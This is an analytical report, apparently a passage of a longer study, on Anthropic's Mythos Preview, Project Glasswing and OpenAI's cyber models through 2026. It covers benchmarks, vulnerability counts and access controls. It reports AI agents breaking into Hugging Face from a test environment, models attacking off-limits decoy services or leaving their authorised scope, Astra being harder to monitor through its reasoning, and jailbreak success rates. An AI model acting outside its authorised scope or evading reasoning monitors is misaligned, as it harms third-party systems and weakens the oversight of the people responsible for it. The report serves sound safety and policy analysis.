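Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to get from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

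Those flaws already had fixes. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details that can't be used to recover them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check whether they match the hash. A match would show that Anthropic had written down the finding by April, but not that the flaw was serious.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could scan open-source code as well as their own. Most of the launch partners count as "keystone defenders" under the differential access framework. Google and Microsoft also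 sell competing security models, so Anthropic was giving access to its rivals.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Anthropic's Opus model at $5 and $25, one-fifth of those prices.

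Anthropic also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws partners had fixed. It published *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) on 22 May, halfway to that deadline. Anthropic said that by then the partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. One partner, a bank, had used the model to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

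On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glasswing now had about 200 members, but Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A slightly stronger model, Mythos 5, followed a week later, and in October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a new scheme with three access tiers.

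### Skill that nobody trained for

Anthropic's security researchers called the model's cyber abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", in a post quoted by harshitrathod.pages.dev (2026), and said that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for them. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. A model can learn a lot about security without being taught to attack, because ordinary programming material is full of bug reports, memory errors and fixes.

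The explanation is plausible because writing an exploit is a long programming job that can fail at many points, so a modest gain in general ability can look like a sudden leap in exploit development. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would complete all ten in about 11% of attempts. If general improvements raised its reliability to 95% per step, it would complete all ten in about 60% of attempts.

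The results are consistent with this. On ExploitGym, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited the assigned flaw in 15 tasks, and Mythos Preview did so in 157. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post, reports that the improvement appeared in all three of the test's categories. Training on one kind of exploit would more likely have produced uneven gains, but training on many kinds would also have produced even gains, and only Anthropic knows what the training included.

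If Anthropic is right, competition on cyber leaderboards matters less than it seems. Labs compete over coding ability because customers pay for it, and a model that is good enough at coding will learn to write exploits even if its developer never enters it for ExploitGym. A regulator who penalised only deliberate exploit training, as in the game between two labs, would miss models that gained the ability this way. Premise 1 is also more credible, because any rival with a strong enough coding model would soon have similar abilities.

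The competition may still be harmful. A lab can deliberately train its model in cyber tasks to add to the skill it picks up from coding, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber. The race to build the best general model is also a race in cyber capability, and Anthropic is an eager participant. When announcing its most cautious release, it argued that such abilities are another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

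### Seven months ahead of trend

In June, Epoch AI tried to determine whether Mythos Preview was really a leap in cyber capability. It combined the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks it had collected into one index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index of AI ability. That method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so it can compare models even when they haven't all taken the same tests. A model gets more credit for doing well on a test that most other models fail.

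The researchers lowered the maximum scores on CyberGym and ExploitGym to allow for faulty or impossible tasks, and found that the exact maximum used for ExploitGym made little difference. They then fitted a straight line to the progress since early 2025 and measured how far above it each new model was.

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, so Anthropic had in April a model that the trend would have predicted for about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The overlap between the intervals overstates the doubt about which model was stronger, because an error in the trend line would move both estimates in the same direction. Mythos Preview also did better in direct comparisons on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

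Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests: those two benchmarks, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and a set of cryptocurrency programs that Anthropic assembled. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the Institute's networks, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. The index left that result out because the Institute hadn't published the average score the calculation needed. The Institute was more measured, calling the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

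Some of the early disagreement about how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5 came from people testing different versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had an early version and a much stronger one, which it gave to Glasswing members in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who said in the spring that the two models were about equal were often right about the version they had in mind.

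The index mostly measures exploit development, where Epoch AI concluded that the advance was large and clear. Epoch AI was much less sure about vulnerability discovery, because every public test of finding flaws in source code was already too easy.

### More flaws, or more money spent looking

Epoch AI lacked a good test of vulnerability discovery, so it counted real vulnerabilities. Publicly reported vulnerabilities usually get an entry in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI looked at entries from 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, Mozilla and Linux. The number of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A later count by Epoch AI (2026) found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview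 was about 490.

The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was responsible, but the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on the tool they use. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times the baseline, which a company could in principle reach with an older model by searching more than 3.6 times as much, since the easy flaws run out first. Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching. At the later list price, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added more money. Epoch AI therefore couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

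The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new high- and critical-severity vulnerability entries across the whole industry in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. The rise was steeper among Epoch AI's 21 organisations, many of which were Glasswing partners, although the comparison is rough because the two counts use different baselines. A steeper rise would be expected if Glasswing made a difference, but better-funded searches with an ordinary model could have produced the same pattern.

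Mozilla's results come closer to a fair test because its team searched the same program, the Firefox browser, with both models. It fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 using Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 using an early version of Mythos Preview. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who quoted Mozilla's account in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), considered the second number extraordinary. The second search was also harder, since Mozilla had already fixed the bugs found in the first. But Mozilla's figures don't include how much computing each search used, so they can't show how many flaws each model found per dollar.

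Mozilla hadn't seen any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. It was impressed by how quickly Mythos found them. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, drew the hopeful conclusion that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all".

### One flaw in curl

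The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a data-transfer program that runs in practically every phone, car and television. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. He never received it, but someone with access ran a scan for the project, and Stenberg published the outcome on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

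The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team confirmed one, which it rated low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Stenberg counts three as false positives and one as an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

| Organisation | What it searched | What it reported |
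|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Firefox 150 | 271 vulnerabilities, compared with 22 in an earlier search using Opus 4.6 |
| Cloudflare | Its own critical systems | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical |
| Palo Alto Networks | Its own products | A year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, using several developers' models |
| AWS | Some of its best-tested code | Further places to strengthen the code |
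| curl | 178,000 lines of code | One low-severity vulnerability and about twenty other bugs |

Curl is a much smaller program than Firefox, and its developers had already scanned it with other AI tools, leading to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Epoch AI took the result to mean that the earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found.

Later events make that hard to accept. By late May, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, only one of which came from the Mythos scan. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another release with 22, including one of high severity. By November the year's total had reached 81. Some of these flaws may be in code written after the scan, and researchers had better tools by then. Still, the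 scan missed most of the flaws that were in curl in May. A longer search might have found more, but nobody gave curl the weeks of work that Firefox got.

The partners' reports are more enthusiastic, but none of the partners is neutral. They had free credits, and several of them, including Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, sell security products. On launch day Palo Alto Networks said the model had found complex vulnerabilities that older models "missed entirely", and urged everyone to modernise their defences. CrowdStrike said, "If you want to deploy AI, you need security". *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) includes both statements. More usefully, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks observed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first.

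Mythos Preview's main advantage in defensive work may be that it can write exploits to test whether suspected vulnerabilities are real, so people spend less time on false alarms. Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Of the 1,752 serious-looking results checked by late May, most of them by six independent security firms, 90.6% were real vulnerabilities.

The model was a poorer judge of severity. Mythos Preview had rated all 1,752 findings as high or critical, but the reviewers agreed for only 62.4%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had scored. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The same thing happened at curl in November, when an Anthropic scanning service reported 45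 vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Large totals based on a model's own ratings are therefore likely to be much too high.

### Marketing, scarce computing power or caution

Stenberg concluded from the curl scan that the hype around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". In June, Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He denied that the model was better than others at finding vulnerabilities, and he objected that Anthropic was withholding the details while asking people to trust it. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) advised company boards not to pay Anthropic a premium for the model's security abilities until someone had verified them independently.

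The critics had good reason to be suspicious in April. Anthropic was making dramatic claims about a product that few people could examine, and it had chosen most of those people. The announcement also emphasised the thousands of flaws the model had found, but the evidence of a leap in capability has turned out to be weakest for discovery. Anthropic conceded in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. The startup AISLE had already reported that small open-weight models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase flaws.

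Anthropic's stated reason for restricting the model, however, was mainly exploit development. Cheng and colleagues wrote that they were most worried about its ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench also grew from 18 complete exploits to 21 when they included runs in which the harness prompted agents to keep going. The other models still had none in that harness.

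They also tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, taking $35 million in simulation. The next best model took about $20 million. The result on a V8 flaw was more telling. The publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who co-created ExploitBench, had once discussed the same approach with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

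This evidence has limits. Anthropic ran its own models on both academic benchmarks, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts, and the smart contract test is Anthropic's own. All of the evidence also appeared more than six weeks after the launch, because no public benchmark in April was hard enough to show the difference. But it shows whether the model can exploit flaws, whereas the curl scan tested only whether it could find them.

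A shortage of computing power could explain the small launch, but the terms of Glasswing don't fit this explanation very well. A model that costs five times as much as Opus is probably expensive to run, and a company without enough chips to serve everyone might prefer to present the shortage as caution. But such a company could have raised the price further or capped usage, and had no obvious reason to give away $100 million of computing or to select customers by how many people depend on their software. A shortage could still have made the decision to restrict access easier. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more paying customers, it gave up less revenue, and the restriction is weaker evidence of a race to the top.

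Anthropic held that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first and release models of this class to the public once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity, but the gap in exploit development is wide enough to justify the restriction whatever its motive. Epoch AI likewise concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype.

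### Whether defenders came out ahead

The strongest support for premise 2 comes from organisations that own their code and have the staff to fix it. Mozilla found 271 flaws and shipped the fixes in a single release, so every user who updated was safer. Cloudflare could do much the same with its 400 serious bugs. These are large gains, and no comparable tool was on general sale to attackers at the time.

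It's less clear that the gains required Mythos Preview. If older models could find many of the same flaws, much of what Glasswing achieved came from the money and the sense of emergency, both of which Anthropic could have provided with a model it already sold to the public. The restricted model produced fewer false alarms and better evidence of which flaws were dangerous, and in Firefox at least, it probably found more flaws. Those benefits are real but smaller than the leap in exploit development, the capability that would help an attacker most. The premise therefore depends heavily on keeping the model away from attackers, but people without approval did use it.

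Early access by other people can even burden volunteer projects. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. The reports were good and came from researchers using many different models, but Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July so that its maintainers could rest. Some other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had listed only 217 of its nearly 38,000 open-source findings as fixed.

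There was little sign during 2026 that attackers were benefiting from these discoveries. VulnCheck, the security firm where Garrity works, traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. As of July, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Rapid7 found that the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities held steady at about 40 in the second quarter, even as disclosures of serious vulnerabilities doubled.

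VulnCheck treats its low count as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that the programme worked, since attackers may never get to use a flaw that a defender finds and fixes first. The count also covers only flaws credited to Anthropic, and partners normally take the credit for bugs they find in their own products. Attackers generally didn't have Mythos Preview, so their behaviour shows little about what they would have done with it. Premise 2 held for Mozilla, and probably for the other large partners, while few outsiders could use the model. For projects like curl, the benefit depended less on access to a stronger model than on having enough people to handle its findings.

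## OpenAI's cyber models, from Trusted Access to GPT-6 Cyber

When Anthropic picked about 50 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already developing a scheme for thousands of people, in which anyone doing security work could apply and OpenAI would verify their identity. The scheme began in February 2026, when OpenAI loosened the safeguards on a general model for users who proved who they were. By November OpenAI was also selling models it had trained specially for security work, and it rated the newest at the top level of its own cybersecurity scale. OpenAI has published a good deal about what it trained these models to do, which makes them the best evidence so far on whether developers train models for attack.

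### Fewer refusals for people who prove who they are

OpenAI's models had improved quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). As the models improved, their safeguards became more important but also hindered people with legitimate requests more often.

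On 5 February 2026 OpenAI opened a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside a general coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), users who verified their identity faced fewer obstacles, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. The rules still forbade everyone to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits but announced no specialised model.

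OpenAI released the first of those, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on 14 April, one week after Mythos Preview. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. It could also search compiled programs for flaws or malware without the source code, which can help a company check a product it has bought or an attacker look for flaws in someone else's. OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams at the time, but offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to a limited number of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

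OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It had trained the model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using requests about a publicly known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote one but refused to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber did both, and broke into a test service. Nothing in the request established who owned the target, so OpenAI had to rely on approving and monitoring the user to prevent misuse.

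OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider security programme, on 12 May, according to Morano (2026). The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 22 June, and this time OpenAI had made the model more skilled as well as more permissive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the model scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests long searches for flaws in complex software, it scored 69.8%, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5.5.

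| Date in 2026 | Model | What OpenAI changed in training | Who could use it | Nearby launch by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Nothing specific to the programme | Users who verified their identity | Two months before Mythos Preview |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fewer refusals, analysis of compiled programs | Vetted vendors, organisations and researchers | One week after Mythos Preview |
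| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | Fewer refusals | Some defenders of critical infrastructure | Five days before Microsoft's first MDASH score |
| 22 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | Fewer refusals, more skill | Verified defenders, in a limited release | About two weeks after Mythos 5 |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Zero-day discovery, exploit chains, still fewer refusals | Approved users in the Daybreak Red tier | Two weeks after Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
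| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | More skill, staying within authorised scope | A select group of Daybreak Red customers | One week after Gemini 4 Carbon |

Commentators often treated these launches as replies to a rival. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presented the April model as OpenAI's answer to Mythos, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought it looked like one. The dates alone can't establish this, because Anthropic, Microsoft and Google made so many announcements that every day between 7 April and 5 November was within three weeks of one. Trusted Access also predates Mythos Preview by two months, and Shao notes that Fortune had reported OpenAI's plans for GPT-6 Cyber in September, a month before Google released Gemini 4 Carbon.

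The way OpenAI presented the models is better evidence of competition. In June it advertised GPT-5.5-Cyber's CyberGym score as the highest it had measured from a single model, and Neowin published an article titled *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. OpenAI was clearly competing for scores by then, though that doesn't prove it trained the model for that purpose.

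### What OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to do

On 10 August OpenAI split Daybreak access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with the outer safeguards removed for work like code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red gives them specialised models for finding vulnerabilities, testing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber launched in the Red tier the same day.

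OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find zero-days and to develop exploit chains, which combine several exploits to get past successive defences. OpenAI's purpose is defensive, and defenders do need to know which flaws are dangerous. But attackers use the same skills, and a developer that deliberately improves a model at exploit development is training it for attack. Anthropic, by contrast, says that Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from general improvements in coding.

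It is harder to establish whether competition caused OpenAI to do this. OpenAI says it acted because its customers kept meeting refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) confirms that many defenders had the same trouble with other developers' models. But while complaints about refusals are a reason to make a model more permissive, they are not obviously a reason to make it better at building exploits.

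OpenAI measured the change in refusals with an internal test of advanced requests about exploit chains, bypassing login checks, and taking control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

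These figures measure how often a model responds, not how often its exploits work. Blue access removes the system that screens requests, but that made almost no difference for this kind of request because OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse. Only further training raised the completion rate to 95.0%, so GPT-5.6-Cyber rarely refuses requests in this category. If a thief gets into a user's account, the model's refusals are therefore unlikely to stop them, and OpenAI has to rely on other safeguards.

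One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a tool that would bypass the Mac's protection for stored passwords and decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Sol refused with and without Blue access, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. A company might want such a tool to show its managers what a thief could take from an employee's laptop. A thief could use the same tool to steal that data, so preventing misuse depends heavily on whom OpenAI approves.

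The specialised training did much less to improve skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. It also beat Sol on an internal test in which the model receives the current version of an open-source program and must demonstrate the most damaging zero-day it can and assess its severity accurately. But it did worse than Sol on two other tests. In one, the model had to find vulnerabilities in a program and write a good report on each, and OpenAI attributes the lower score to reports that were sometimes too short. On the other, ExploitBench, Sol performed best within the standard limit of 300 turns and used fewer tokens. Doubling the limit narrowed the gap.

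OpenAI's explanation for the first loss is reasonable, since a terse report doesn't make a model worse at finding flaws. The ExploitBench result is more surprising, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for exploit development. Sol's occasional refusals could also have lowered its scores on the tests where GPT-5.6-Cyber beat it, which would make the benefit of specialised training look larger than it was. This evidence suggests that OpenAI tried to train the model in an attacker's skills, but mostly made it less likely to refuse.

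GPT-5.6-Cyber was still very capable. OpenAI says researchers used it to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an ordinary user greater control, as well as three critical flaws in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. The security firm SpecterOps, an early customer, said it had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks of intermittent effort. Neither claim compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol on the same work.

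### The Critical threshold and the delay of Astra

The High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, covers working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems and meaningful help with stealthy intrusions. In February, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High. It also rated Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High, because it concluded that specialised training hadn't improved GPT-5.6-Cyber enough to put it in the level above.

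That level is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits, without human intervention.
- The model can devise a new attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

High and Critical models differ mainly in how much they can do alone. A High model makes a skilled attacker faster, while a Critical model could give someone with little skill most of what a team of experts would provide. A Critical model could also do damage without any attacker, if it pursued a goal by breaking into systems that nobody had told it to touch. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. These must be in place during development as well as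 before release, because a Critical model could act without authorisation even if it never left the company.

OpenAI first applied the rule to Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a weaker model that refused far fewer requests.

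By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. Astra took control much more often than Sol while producing far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two zero-days. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

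A security incident in July also contributed to the slowdown. After agents in OpenAI's test environment broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It then continued with smaller experiments but kept some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted one large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones in September.

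The new safeguards included better refusals. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while Sol refused 59%. The remaining 8.5% could matter a lot if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and refusals are only one layer of protection. Classifiers also screen requests, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors them across conversations, which should make repeated attempts easier to catch.

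To prevent unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied on training and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. It built a test based on the July intrusion, with decoy systems that a model might attack instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, without production safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. That weakens one of OpenAI's safeguards, although the same article reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

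OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever deployed broadly. The public release did not include Astra's advanced cyber abilities, which went first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow.

The delay is fairly good evidence that a capability threshold can change what a developer does, since OpenAI held back a model it could have sold. It is unclear how much OpenAI gave up, because Astra had no public release date. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, tested the model against it and decided when the safeguards were good enough. A company under more pressure to release could have made a more convenient judgment at any of those steps, and outsiders would have struggled to show that it was wrong.

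### GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained from Astra and released on 5 November, has the same Critical rating. OpenAI wanted it to be better at vulnerability research and less likely to act outside the systems a researcher had permission to test. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) give the main results, nearly all of which come from OpenAI's own tests.

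| Measure | GPT-6 Cyber | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym score | 48.5% | 32.1% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |
| Linux vulnerabilities with a working exploit | 948 | 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Test runs in which the model left its authorised scope | 0.07% | 5.51% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

Since some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible, 48.5% is about three-quarters of what a perfect agent would score. It is also a large gain over GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1%. That earlier score is lower than the 39.5% OpenAI reported in June for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older and supposedly weaker model, probably because OpenAI had moved to a new, more isolated version of the test by August. GPT-5.6-Cyber did beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on that version, so a chart of all OpenAI's published scores would show a decline that probably didn't happen.

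In the Linux study, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948, or 55%. An attacker would need an ordinary account on the machine to use one, so these exploits are more useful for deepening an intrusion than for starting it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of an automated run that validated the 948 flaws and drafted patches for them at $1.2 million, or only about $1,270 per flaw. An attacker could skip the patches and would need only one working exploit.

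The comparison with Sol used the same harness, which makes the rise from 166 to 948 more convincing. But it doesn't show how much the specialised training contributed, because GPT-6 Cyber started from a much stronger general model. Astra is a fairer comparison. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular, an outside security lab that tested both, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. GPT-5.6-Cyber's results against Sol were similarly mixed. In both generations, most of the skill seems to have come from the general model, so a ban on specialised cyber models would not remove it.

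Irregular's testing is useful because OpenAI, which sells the models, didn't carry it out. Riley also reports that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, which suggests that the best defences still stopped both. That result fits a little awkwardly with a Critical rating, whose definition depends on hardened systems, but Astra had already produced working exploits against a real browser and a real operating system.

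Results from Firefox provide some outside confirmation. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and to show that 30 known flaws were worse than people had thought. Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the new ones. In the spring, Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. After Mozilla fixed them, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, suggested that defenders could finally find every flaw. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but Holley's prediction still looks premature, because researchers found this many serious flaws only a few months later in one of the programs most heavily searched for them.

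The change in GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour is at least as important as its exploit scores. OpenAI tested this by giving models a difficult task alongside supporting services that were easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of these services or otherwise left its scope in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and never when OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment. That is still about seven violations in 10,000 runs without those instructions, and customers' networks will contain opportunities to leave scope that OpenAI didn't think to test. But OpenAI made the model both more skilled and much more obedient in the same release, so the two goals don't have to conflict.

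### Controls on who gets in and what they do

Getting access to GPT-6 Cyber takes several approvals. For Trusted Access, an individual submits a photo of a government ID, which the verification company Persona processes. A business team applies through its OpenAI representative. The specialised Red models need a separate approval under OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, and GPT-6 Cyber needs a further one. Applicants also sign legal attestations and accept limits on what they may use the models for. With these checks, OpenAI at least knows whom to hold responsible, which should deter misuse by some people who apply under their real identity.

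A second set of controls makes an approved account harder to steal. OpenAI required phishing-resistant logins for individual users of its most permissive models from June. From September, it required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts. These are physical devices used to log in, so a thief can't get in just by guessing a password. Organisations in the Red tier must use a central company login with more than one proof of identity. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from approved networks by default, so a stolen access code should not work from anywhere else.

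OpenAI also monitors what approved customers do. This is difficult under an arrangement called zero data retention, in which OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's requests, so the company warned in April that it might limit this option for its permissive models. It had the same concern about access through other companies' platforms, where it may not be able to see who the user is or what they are doing. To get access, a security firm may therefore have to let OpenAI keep records of its confidential work. Those records would be valuable to attackers and might describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

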